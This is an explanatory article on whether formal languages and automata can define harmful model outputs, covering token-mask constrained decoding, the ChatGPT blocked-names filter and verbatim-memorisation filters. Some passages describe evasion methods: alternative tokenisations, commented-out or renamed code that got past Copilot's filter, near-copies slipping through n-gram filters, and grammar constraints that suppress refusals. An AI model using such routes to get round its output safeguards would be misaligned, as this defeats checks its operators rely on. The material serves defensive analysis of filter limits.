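# Can harmful model behaviour be captured by a formal language over output tokens?

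## What is a formal language, and what would it mean for one to capture harm?

A formal language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Computer scientists use formal languages to work out which sequences a machine can recognise and how much memory it needs to do so. The idea applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their output is also a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Companies that run these models want to keep some sequences from ever reaching a user, such as working instructions for a nerve agent or a private person's home address. If a machine could recognise exactly those sequences, a filter could stop them all and let everything else through. Whether such a machine can exist depends partly on mathematics and partly on what people mean by harm.

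### Tokens, strings and languages

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. The list of tokens it can emit stays fixed while people use it. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. The program samples one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model emits a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

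Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, not just from left to right. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) is about constraining these models. A diffusion model's finished output is still a finite sequence of tokens, which is all the definitions below need.

The lecture notes *Introduction to the Theory of Computing* (Watrous, 2020) define an alphabet as a finite, non-empty set of symbols, a string over that alphabet as a finite sequence of its symbols, and a language as any set of such strings. Textbooks usually write Σ for the alphabet and Σ* for the set of all strings over it. For a language model, Σ is the model's set of tokens, and every possible output is a member of Σ*. Any set of outputs therefore counts as a language, including Σ* itself, the empty set, and the set of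 all outputs with a prime number of tokens.

The definition of a formal language does not involve speakers, grammar or meaning. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, warn that because the field uses familiar words, readers are tempted to fall back on their everyday senses. The theory leaves out meaning deliberately. According to *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?*, Noam Chomsky, the linguist who gave the theory its modern form, adopted the idealisation that whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence does not depend on what it means.

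### How hard a language is to recognise

Languages differ in the machinery that it takes to tell members from non-members. Chomsky sorted them into nested classes, each containing the simpler ones.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string once, symbol by symbol, and accepts or rejects it. Suppose that each word is one token and that no output may contain the phrase "attack at dawn". A finite automaton can check this rule with four states, which track how much of the phrase it has just read: nothing, "attack", "attack at", or all of it. The next word of the phrase moves the machine forward. Any other word sends it back to "nothing", except "attack", which leads to the "attack" state because a new copy of the phrase may be starting. Once the machine has read the whole phrase, it stays in that state and rejects the output. A language that some finite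 automaton recognises is called regular. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that any finite list of banned phrases gives a regular language, and that the check takes one step per symbol.

A finite automaton cannot recognise correctly matched brackets. It would have to accept "(()())" and reject "(()", which requires keeping track of how many brackets are still open. If an automaton has ten states, then at least two of the eleven strings made of zero to ten opening brackets must leave it in the same state. When the closing brackets that complete one of those two strings are added to both, the automaton either accepts both results or rejects both, although only one is correctly matched. The same argument applies to an automaton with any finite number of states, using longer strings.

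A short grammar does describe the set, using a rule in which a matched string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a matched string, a closing bracket and another matched string. Because the rule refers to itself, brackets can nest to any depth. Grammars of this kind generate what are called context-free languages. A finite automaton can recognise these languages if it is given a stack, a memory that returns only the item most recently put on it. Fitch and Friederici compare the stack to a pile of trays in a cafeteria. For brackets, the machine adds a tray at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. It accepts the string if it never has to take a tray from an empty pile and the pile is empty at the end. Mündler and colleagues note that context-free grammars capture the syntax of common programming languages and data formats, such as C++ and JSON.

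A stack, in turn, is not enough to recognise copying, as in strings of the form w#w, where w is any sequence of 0s and 1s. Nakayama's course notes on the theory of computation use the example 01101#01101. The intuitive reason, according to Ursinus College's *Week 7/8* (2023), is that a stack returns the symbols of the first half in reverse order.

A proof needs more than that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 5* proves that the closely related set ww, which has no # in the middle, is not context-free. It uses the lemma that every long enough string in a context-free language contains two pieces, close together and not both empty, that can be repeated the same number of times without leaving the language. Consider the string of p zeros, p ones, p zeros and p ones, where p is the length of the stretch within which the lemma places both pieces. That stretch touches at most one run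 of zeros and one run of ones, so repeating the pieces makes some run longer than the matching run in the other half, and the two halves are no longer copies.

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape that it can write on and move along in both directions. To check whether a string is in w#w, it crosses off a symbol on the left, moves past the #, checks that the first uncrossed symbol there matches, crosses it off too, and goes back for the next. A machine decides a language if it halts on every input and accepts exactly the strings in the language, which Ogihara (2012) illustrates with w#w. A language is decidable if some Turing machine decides it. Every regular and every context-free language is decidable, and so is w#w, which is not context-free.

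Some sets have no such machine. A Turing machine can accept, reject or run for ever, and the standard example of an undecidable set is the set of programs that eventually halt. One can run a program and answer "yes" when it stops, but if it is still running after a year, the run has not shown whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method gets every case right. The set is still precisely defined, since each program is a finite string and either halts or does not, so a precise definition does not guarantee that an algorithm can decide what belongs to a set.

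### Policies and guards

Amer and colleagues describe model filtering in these terms. The model is a generator, a computable function G that takes a prompt u and a random seed r and returns a finished output G(u, r). A policy is a language B, the set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a computable function F that takes the prompt and the output and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it. The guard must always return an answer, so a check that sometimes runs forever does not qualify. It can otherwise be built in any way, including as a second language model that judges the first one's output.

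A guard is sound if, on every prompt, it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce. It is permissive if it passes every permitted output. It is exact if it is both sound and permissive. For the policy against "attack at dawn", the four-state automaton is exact. A cruder guard that blocks every output containing the word "attack" is sound but not permissive, because it also blocks advice about heart attacks. A guard that blocks an output only when the phrase is the entire output is permissive but not sound.

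A guard that always returns 1 blocks every output, so it is sound for every policy, including a ban on programs that halt. It is also useless, since no user ever receives an answer. A guard that always returns 0 is permissive because it blocks nothing. Either property alone can be achieved with one line of code, so a vendor's promise that a filter blocks all harmful outputs means little until the vendor also says what else the filter blocks.

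Blocking too much can also be unsafe. Amer and colleagues give the example of a security tool that withholds an unfamiliar approach someone needed to recognise a vulnerability. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that soundness is different from safety.

In this model, the guard may use the prompt, but B is a fixed set of outputs, so a given paragraph of chemistry is either forbidden for all readers or allowed for all of them. A policy that distinguishes a toxicologist from a poisoner needs longer strings that include a description of the reader along with the text. The mathematics allows this, but in practice the guard would depend on someone supplying a true description.

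### Why the literal question has a trivial answer

A formal language is any set of strings, so any policy that gives a yes or no for each possible output defines one. Even "forbid whatever the chief executive would dislike" defines a formal language, provided that the verdict on each string stays the same. A formal language can therefore capture harmful behaviour in the literal sense, but this does not help anyone who has to build a filter. They need to know whether the set is decidable, whether its recogniser is small enough to build, whether anyone can write the set down, and whether it matches the harm that people care about.

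Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to emit every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard for such a model classifies every finite string correctly, so it decides the policy.

A decidable language can still be impractical to check, because decidability puts no limit on time or memory. For example, a finite list of forbidden outputs is always decidable by lookup, even if the list is too long for any computer to store. Amer and colleagues also cite a result by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, an exact filter can exist when no efficient one does.

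Writing the set down can be impossible because there are more languages than definitions, a limit that does not depend on computers. Suppose a numbered list contained every language over an alphabet. If we also number the strings, shortest first, we can form the language that contains string n exactly when language n on the list does not. This new language differs from language n on string n, for every n, so the list was incomplete. Watrous gives this argument, which goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor, for sets of whole numbers, and it also applies to languages because strings can be numbered. Definitions are finite texts, which can all be put on a numbered list, so most languages have no definition.

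That result matters little in practice, because nobody is asking for a filter for a set that nobody can describe. The more common difficulty is that a company that writes "no content that facilitates serious harm" has not said which strings it means. Amer and colleagues say that a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it. How they specify it determines whether exact enforcement is possible.

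Mathematics cannot prove that a formal language matches actual harm. A guard that blocks only the exact phrase "attack at dawn" lets through "attack at first light", which means the same thing. The guard enforces its policy correctly, and the policy is decidable, quick to check and easy to write down, but it fails to capture the harm. By contrast, the set of halting programs can be defined precisely in one line, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to the set.

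### Rules about symbols and rules about meaning

Much of the disagreement over filters depends on what kind of rule a policy states. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2023) divides the constraints a provider might impose into syntactic and semantic ones. Its syntactic example is a ban on outputs containing any ethnic slur from a supplied set, and its semantic example is a ban on outputs giving instructions for illegal activities. Applying the syntactic rule requires only the symbols and the set of slurs, whereas the semantic rule depends on what the text means or what someone could do with it.

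A text can break either kind of rule, syntactic or semantic, without breaking the other. A historian who quotes a slur from a 1930s pamphlet breaks the syntactic rule without insulting anyone. A clear guide to picking a neighbour's lock can pass a syntactic test because all its words could appear in a hardware catalogue. Glukhov and colleagues make the second point in general terms, saying that a string may satisfy every syntactic test and still be semantically impermissible.

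Whether a property is syntactic or semantic does not determine how hard it is to check. No finite automaton can decide whether a string has the form w#w, although this is a purely syntactic property. Truth is a semantic property, yet an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement in the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, a result that Amer and colleagues cite as a limit on their own theorems. Even when a semantic policy is undecidable, how much that matters in practice is open to argument. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the conference version of the same work, concede that undecidability establishes only that some unverifiable cases exist, that attackers may not reliably find them, and that insisting on verifiability may be too conservative.

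The later version also rewords the syntactic example slightly. It still says the output must contain no ethnic slurs, but no longer mentions the supplied set. This makes the rule somewhat more semantic. A finite automaton can check an output against a list, but without a list somebody first has to judge which words are slurs, and some words are slurs in one sentence and harmless in another.

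## Which rules about text can a finite automaton enforce token by token?

A finite automaton can enforce any rule that takes one pass over the text and a fixed amount of memory to check. Such rules can ban listed slurs, secret keys in a known format, and card numbers with a valid check digit. A provider can discard a finished output that breaks the rule, or apply the rule while the model is writing so that the forbidden text never appears. The second technique, called constrained decoding, gives zero probability at each step to every token that would break the rule. Engineers mostly use it to produce valid data formats or program code. According to Mündler and colleagues, commercial providers let customers restrict a model's output to JSON or to a context-free grammar.

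### From a rule to a token mask

A pattern describes the permitted texts, such as "any text that does not contain 'bad'". A program converts the pattern into a finite automaton that reads characters, then works out which tokens may come next in each state. A token may come next if, after the automaton reads the token's characters, some continuation still leads to an accepted text. The end marker, which has no characters, is allowed only if the text so far is already accepted. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a token mask in this way, as a list with a 1 for each token that may come next and a 0 for each that may not.

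While the model writes, five steps repeat:

1. The model computes a score for every token.
2. The decoding program looks up the mask for the automaton's current state.
3. The program sets the score of every token marked 0 to minus infinity. When it converts scores to probabilities, those tokens get zero, and the others grow in proportion so that the total is still one.
4. The program samples a token from the new probabilities.
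5. The automaton reads that token's characters and moves to a new state.

Suppose a toy model has six tokens (b, a, d, ba, ad and bad) and a rule that "bad" may not appear in the output. The automaton needs three working states, for texts that end in "b", texts that end in "ba", and all others. A fourth state rejects. The table gives the state each token leads to.

| Text so far ends in | b | a | d | ba | ad | bad |
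|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | b | neither | neither | ba | neither | masked |
| "b" | b | ba | neither | ba | masked | masked |
| "ba" | b | neither | masked | ba | neither | masked |

At the start, only the token "bad" would complete the forbidden text. After "b", the token "ad" would complete it too. After "ba", the token "d" would complete it, but "ad" would not, because the text would become "baad". Suppose that after "ba" the model gives "d" a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.1 and the end marker 0.3. The mask removes "d", and the other probabilities are divided by 0.4 so that they sum to 1, which gives "a" a probability of 0.25 and the end marker 0.75.

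### Why the rule has to apply to text

The simpler rule of banning only the token "bad" would leave the toy model three other ways to spell the word: as ba and d, as b and ad, or as b, a and d. Each way of cutting a text into tokens is called a tokenisation. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) give the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 models normally split into "p" and "enguin" but which can also be split into "peng" and "uin". They point out that the number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If every piece of a word were a token, a ten-letter word would have 512 tokenisations, because each of the nine gaps between letters could be cut or left uncut. Real vocabularies contain only some of the pieces, so the true number is lower.

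A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one standard way, but a model generates one token at a time and can produce the same text from other tokens. Banning the standard token "bad" makes these alternatives more likely, because part of that token's probability goes to "b" and "ba".

Some vocabularies contain different tokens with the same spelling, so a provider that lists forbidden token sequences would have to include every duplicate. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both spell "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. The Llama 3 figure is larger than the model's vocabulary because it counts pairs, and 100 tokens with the same spelling make 4,950 pairs. An automaton that reads characters instead of tokens treats duplicates alike.

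A rule about text can also be reused with a different model. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports vocabularies ranging from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 to 262,000 in Gemma 3. For a new vocabulary, the provider keeps the pattern and has a program recompute the masks. Translating the rule from text to tokens adds no states to the automaton, and a token sequence passes exactly when the text it spells would pass.

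The automaton often has to read bytes, the units in which computers store text, because some tokens contain only part of a character. Li and colleagues traced some wrongly rejected texts to a component written as if every character fit inside a single token.

### What fits in a fixed number of states

Fixed formats are the easiest case. Suppose a company's secret keys consist of "key-" followed by 20 digits. An automaton that looks for them anywhere in a text needs 25 states, one for each number of matching characters from 0 to 23 and one for rejection. When a character doesn't match, it falls back as the automaton for "attack at dawn" does.

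Many fixed phrases can share one automaton. When the text stops matching one phrase, the automaton moves to the state for the longest ending of the text that is also the beginning of a phrase. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such an automaton for 100 phrases totalling 2,000 characters. It has only 952 states because phrases that begin alike share states. The paper uses it to detect when a model starts to call a tool, but the same construction works for banning phrases.

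Rules about order are regular too. A bank might forbid its chatbot from writing "returns" directly after "guaranteed", or anywhere later in the same sentence. The second rule takes little more memory, since the automaton only has to track whether "guaranteed" has occurred since the last full stop.

A rule that bans a whole word, such as "hell", may still have to allow longer words that begin with it, such as "hello". After the letters "hell", the automaton cannot reject yet, because an "o" may follow. It can't accept either, because the text is not allowed to end there. The mask therefore removes the end marker and every token that begins with a space or a full stop, so the model has to add another letter.

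Payment card numbers are a less obvious case. Many have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit that helps catch typing errors. The test, called the Luhn checksum, doubles the first digit, the third and so on up to the fifteenth, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, then adds up these results and the other eight digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For the well-known test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits become 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits are all 1s, so the total is 30 and the number is valid.

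Only the last digit of the running total matters, so the automaton has to track how many digits it has read (0 to 16) and the total modulo 10. For example, the last digit of the total is 8 after "4", 9 after "41", and 1 after "411", because 9 + 2 = 11. This gives at most 17 × 10 = 170 states, plus one for rejection. At one bit per token, the masks for all 170 states and Llama 3's 128,256 tokens take up 2.7 megabytes.

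To find card numbers in running text, the automaton can restart its count at each new run of digits and test the first sixteen. At the sixteenth digit, the mask blocks the one digit out of ten that would complete a valid number, so the model has to write a different one. This satisfies the rule but doesn't keep the card number private, since the first fifteen digits are already visible and anyone can work out the last one from the checksum. A provider that wants to keep card numbers private would do better to check the finished text and withhold it if it contains one.

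A small change to a rule can make its automaton enormous. Suppose the rule has to cover any 16 consecutive digits, including those inside a longer run. Then all of the last 15 digits matter, because each could belong to a valid number that is still incomplete. For any two different sequences of 15 digits, some continuation breaks the rule after one but not yet after the other, so the automaton needs at least 10¹⁵ states, too many to store a mask for each. A program can still enforce the rule by keeping the last 15 digits in memory and computing each mask when needed, so the number of states is an obstacle only for methods that list them all in advance.

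Providers usually have several rules, and a single automaton can enforce them together if each of its states represents a combination of states, one from each rule's automaton. The key rule and the card rule together need at most 25 × 171 = 4,275 states. Running the automata side by side and allowing only the tokens that every mask allows would need fewer states, but it can leave the model with no allowed token. For example, one rule might ban "hell" as a whole word and another might ban every longer word that begins with it. After "hel", the first rule allows an "l" because "hello" could follow, and the second allows it because the word could end there. Once the model has written that "l", no token satisfies both rules. The combined automaton avoids this by masking the "l".

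### Adding a stack

Data formats and programming languages contain nested brackets, so checking them requires a stack. JSON puts lists in square brackets and records in curly ones, and either can contain the other. The parser, the program that checks the text against the grammar, uses its stack to store the brackets that are still open.

The mask now depends on the stack as well as on the state. The model may write the token `]}` after `{"sizes": [1, 2`, where it closes the list and then the record, but not after `[[1, 2`, where the outer bracket is square. The parser has to read below the top of the stack to tell these cases apart. Since stacks can grow without limit, no finite table can have a row for every possible stack.

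Testing every token in the vocabulary at every step would mean 262,000 checks per generated token for Gemma 3. Grammar engines, the programs that compute these masks, avoid most of these checks. The original XGrammar sorts tokens in advance into those a grammar state always allows, those it never allows, and those whose validity depends on the rest of the stack, so only the last group needs checking during generation. LLGuidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree and, once it has rejected the beginning of a token, skips every other token that begins the same way.

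PSC, the method of Li and colleagues, returns to the finite automaton. They proved that, for any token, the parser configurations that allow it form a regular language if the grammar is deterministic, as most programming languages' grammars are. A finite automaton can therefore read the parser's stack as a string and end in a state that gives the whole mask. With Llama 3's vocabulary, PSC took about 2.4 microseconds per mask, both for JSON with a prescribed structure and for Java. LLGuidance, the fastest alternative in their tests, took 73 microseconds for JSON and 1,352 for Java. However, PSC needs preparation beforehand, which took about half a minute for each JSON structure, eight minutes for Java, and 1.3 hours and some 250 gigabytes of memory for the database language SQL.

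Other tests rank the engines differently. Li and colleagues, who developed XGrammar-2, report that it averages 126 microseconds per mask on about 11,000 JSON structures and slows complete tool-calling responses by at most 6%. They measured more than 1,000 microseconds per token for LLGuidance on one tool-calling format. In the PSC tests, by contrast, the latest version of XGrammar needed about 26,000 microseconds per mask for JSON. Each group found its own engine fastest, on different tasks and hardware, so these figures are more useful for estimating orders of magnitude than for choosing an engine.

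Enforcing JSON now slows output modestly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared output speed with and without a JSON constraint on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. With eight requests at a time, the constraint slowed Qwen3-8B from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063. Both drops were smaller than the predicted one of at least half.

Enforcing a programming language's grammar can slow generation far more. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, tested XGrammar-2 on C++ and on Bython, a variant of Python that uses braces and semicolons. For single requests, the engine roughly doubled the total time for C++ and multiplied it by up to nine for Bython. Requests that run together all wait for the slowest mask, and with 16 Bython requests the test had not finished after 24 hours. Sullivan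 and Koller group tokens that are interchangeable under the grammar, so that the engine checks only one token per group. For C++, Llama 3's 128,256 tokens fall into about 3,100 groups. With this grouping, the 16 Bython requests took between 1.2 and 2 times as long as they did without constraints.

Diffusion models need another method because they can fill in blanks in any order, so there is no single "text so far". All the ways of filling the blanks in a partial text form a regular language. Mündler and colleagues' program checks whether the grammar allows any text in this language, and rejects the model's latest token if it does not. On average, this less than doubled the time the models needed.

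These methods are exact in theory, but the software that implements them sometimes rejects valid text or accepts invalid text. Li and colleagues found that an engine called Formatron accepted only 67% of a set of valid SQL queries, because it rejected a common way of renaming columns. Sullivan and Koller report that two other engines, GreatGramma and SynCode, sometimes fail to mask invalid tokens. Accepting invalid text is the worse mistake if the rule is meant to prevent harm.

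### How masking changes what a model writes

Masking also changes how often the model writes texts that break no rule. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, give the formula. If P(v) is the model's own probability for the next token v, and Z is the sum of P over all the tokens that the mask allows, then the new probability of an allowed token is

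P′(v) = P(v) / Z.

The probability of a whole output is the product of these values over its tokens. Z varies between steps and between texts, so masking makes some permitted outputs much more likely without changing the probability of others.

Suppose the toy model begins with "ba" half the time and with "a" half the time. After "ba", it adds "d" in 90% of cases and stops in 10%. After "a", it always stops. Without a rule, it writes "bad" 45% of the time, "ba" 5% and "a" 50%. If a provider discards every "bad" and reruns the model until it produces something else, users see "ba" 9% of the time and "a" 91%. With masking, the model still begins with "ba" half the time, but it cannot add "d", so it stops there. Users then see "ba" 50% of the time, ten times as often as without the rule. The mask allows "ba" at the first step because a permitted continuation exists, even if that continuation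 is unlikely.

Rerunning the model until its output follows the rule keeps the permitted outputs in their original proportions, but it can be slow. It takes 1.8 attempts on average in this example, and would take 1,000 if the model broke the rule 99.9% of the time.

Masking improves outputs on some tasks and worsens them on others. In Sullivan and Koller's tests, it raised the share of gpt-oss-20b's Bython programs that passed all their tests from 10.8% to 46.9%, because the model had little training on the language and the mask kept its output within the grammar. On JSON, which models are well trained on, the share of correct answers from Qwen3-4B fell slightly, from 76.5% to 74.7%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also identifies lower accuracy as the main remaining drawback of a JSON constraint, now that the loss of speed is small.

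Even with the mask, only 72% of gpt-oss-20b's Bython programs were syntactically valid. Masking ensures that a valid ending exists, but a model that reaches its length limit (500 tokens in these tests) stops before writing one. This does not matter for a ban on "bad", since cutting a text short cannot put the word into it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that masking also does not guarantee that a generated program will terminate or do what it should. Zhang and colleagues found that imposing a grammar on the form of an output can also suppress a refusal.

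## What do exact text-match filters miss?

An exact text-match filter misses every harmful output that avoids the listed text, and it blocks every harmless output that contains it. A finite automaton can enforce a list of banned strings perfectly, so these mistakes come from the choice of list. Companies have used such lists to try to block false statements about real people and copies of a model's training text.

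### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reports that when someone asked who he was, the reply broke off partway, the text already on the screen disappeared, and the message "I'm unable to produce a response" replaced it. Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

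The block was in the ChatGPT app, not in the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt does not contain the name, but a correct reply would, so the filter probably checked the output. The filter was also strict about spelling, as IFLScience found that ChatGPT repeated "David Meyer" without trouble.

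Two of the six people had complained publicly about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT produced a claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue for defamation. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

Turley is a law professor at George Washington University. According to the ABA Journal, the false claim about him arose when another law professor asked ChatGPT for a list of law professors who had sexually harassed someone. The answer included Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that the alleged harassment was set on a student trip to Alaska that never happened, and that OpenAI never contacted him about the claim.

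The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked for a block and did not know why there was one. Nobody found a reason for the block on Faber, a television news anchor.

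OpenAI confirmed little about the blocks. A spokesman told the New York Times (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024) that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company did not comment on individual cases. OpenAI also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block in early December 2024. The other five names still caused errors at that point, and Turley was still writing about the block on his own name in mid-December.

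Reporters inferred the rest. Ars Technica attributed the blocked names to a filter that OpenAI created after Hood's complaint and extended to other people who complained. Techdirt called this speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI reads all of his articles and had not disputed the claim, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI does not discuss individual cases. The timing supports the explanation for Hood, since a Techdirt reader had noticed the error about a month after he threatened to sue. But the explanation does not fit Zittrain, who had made no complaint, or Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation and whose name ChatGPT would still write.

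If the filter was meant to prevent false statements about these people, it blocked far too much. It also blocked true ones, and it affected everyone who shared a listed name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. One real David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already faced blocked payments and disrupted travel in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias.

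The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website could include a listed name to prevent ChatGPT from reading its pages.

The filter also blocked too little, because a false accusation can identify someone without naming them. "The George Washington University law professor who argued before Congress against impeaching Donald Trump" identifies Turley well enough to damage his reputation. A filter that matches only his full name lets through that description and any accusation attached to it. A list of names also protects only the people already on it, so the next person the model falsely accuses of a crime has to discover the claim and complain before being added.

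As far as outsiders could tell, the filter was an exact guard for the policy "no reply contains the string 'Jonathan Turley'". It was neither sound nor permissive as a guard for the policy "no reply defames Jonathan Turley", because it could allow defamatory replies that didn't contain the string and it blocked harmless replies that did.

### Filters against copied training text

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, including private information and copyrighted material, and reproduce them word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, notes that commercial training on copyrighted works has made memorisation a question for copyright law as well as machine learning.

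GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has offered an option to block suggestions that match public code. In 2022 this option blocked a suggestion if roughly 150 characters overlapped with a training example. GitHub had not published the details, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built their own filter, MemFree, to find out what this kind of rule can achieve (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

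MemFree checks a model's output against a store of 10-grams, or runs of ten consecutive tokens, from the training text. When the model proposes a token, MemFree looks up the 10-gram made of that token and the nine before it. If the store contains that 10-gram, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to use another one. MemFree looks up only the 10-gram that ends in the new token because it has already checked the earlier ones.

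The store is a Bloom filter, a compact row of bits that all start at 0. To add a 10-gram, the program uses several fixed formulas to compute positions from it, then sets the bit at each position to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the 10-gram was never added. If all of them are 1, either the 10-gram was added or other 10-grams filled the same positions. MemFree therefore occasionally blocks a phrase that isn't in the store, but it never lets a stored 10-gram through.

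The filter's guarantee doesn't cover rare text, so a model can still reproduce a rare passage unchanged. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues left out 10-grams that seldom occur in the training data, because models mostly memorise text that they see repeatedly. In the main experiments, the filter held only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. It took up 1.6 gigabytes, while storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

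Ippolito and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile, their training data, and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original text. MemFree made the outputs much less similar to the originals on average, but some outputs were still close copies, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and".

Suppose the model has memorised a passage and MemFree forces it to change one token. Each of the next nine tokens completes a 10-gram that includes the changed token. None of these 10-grams matches the store, so the model can copy all nine tokens. MemFree then forces another change at the tenth. A 50-token copy therefore needs only five changes, and 90% of it can be identical to the original.

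Ippolito and colleagues counted such near-copies using BLEU, which scores two texts by how many runs of one to four words they share. Identical texts score 1, and a 50-token copy with five evenly spaced changes scores about 0.76 when the standard formula is applied to tokens. They classed an output as memorised if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. Without a filter, up to twice as many outputs passed this test as matched the original exactly, so a filter for exact copies would miss up to half of the memorised outputs. They warn that the threshold probably counts some outputs a human reader would not call copies and misses others that a reader would.

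Copilot's filter had the same gap. Ippolito and colleagues tested it with a well-known function from the video game Quake that quickly computes one divided by a square root. When they typed the function's first lines, Copilot stopped, as it should. When they put a "#" in front of each line, Copilot produced the whole function with a "#" on every line. When they used French variable names, it produced the function with French variable names. These prompts were meant to get around the filter, but unaltered passages of common code also led to near-copies, which passed because they had changed capitals, small errors or spaces in place of tabs.

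### Near-copies in newer models

The GPT-Neo and Copilot results date from 2022, and the models were small or are long out of use. Later work found that near-copying becomes more common as models grow. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026) gave models 50 tokens of a training passage and estimated the probability that they would reproduce the next 50 exactly, and the probability that they would do so with up to five tokens inserted, deleted or substituted. They counted a passage as extractable under each measure if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

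In a sample of Wikipedia passages, 1.42% were extractable exactly from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 2.57% were extractable when near-copies also counted. For the novel *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 7B had 76 passages that were extractable only as near-copies, and Llama 2 70B had 1,606. For 1,289 of those 1,606, an exact copy had zero probability when sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The model produced one such passage 78% of the time with a single change, an extra space after a dash, yet a test for exact copies would put the risk for that passage at zero. All the figures for near-copies are lower bounds, because the search for near-copies does not cover every possible variant.

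*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports obtaining long, nearly verbatim parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, despite the models' safeguards.

A natural repair is to ban near-copies too, though there are too many to list. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens. An automaton can recognise these variants without a list by tracking how many tokens it has read (0 to 50) and how many of them differ from the original (0, 1 or 2). This takes at most 51 × 3 = 153 states, plus one for texts that differ too much. Near-copies in this sense therefore form a regular language, just as exact copies do.

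It is hard to decide how many changes a filter should allow for. If the limit is two, a copy with three changes gets through, but if it is thirty, the filter starts to block texts that merely follow the same standard form, such as resignation letters. No single limit suits every kind of text because, as Ippolito and colleagues point out, what counts as copying differs between English and program code. They also expect that no one will ever finish listing every style of variation in advance.

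Another fix is to match shorter pieces. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) uses a Bloom filter that holds every run of 25 characters in the protected texts. When neighbouring runs in an output match, the program merges them into one quotation, so 76 matches in a row, each starting one character after the last, indicate a quotation of 100 characters. The method always finds quotations of 25 characters or more. To escape it, a copy needs a change about every four or five words, compared with about every seven or eight words of English for a filter that matches runs of ten tokens.

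Shorter pieces also catch more innocent text, since many ordinary phrases occur in some book. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tests MemFree as a comparison method, with pieces as short as three tokens. At that length, one listed novel could block "one of the". The merging step in the 25-character method reduces this problem by letting a provider ignore short matches and act only on long quotations.

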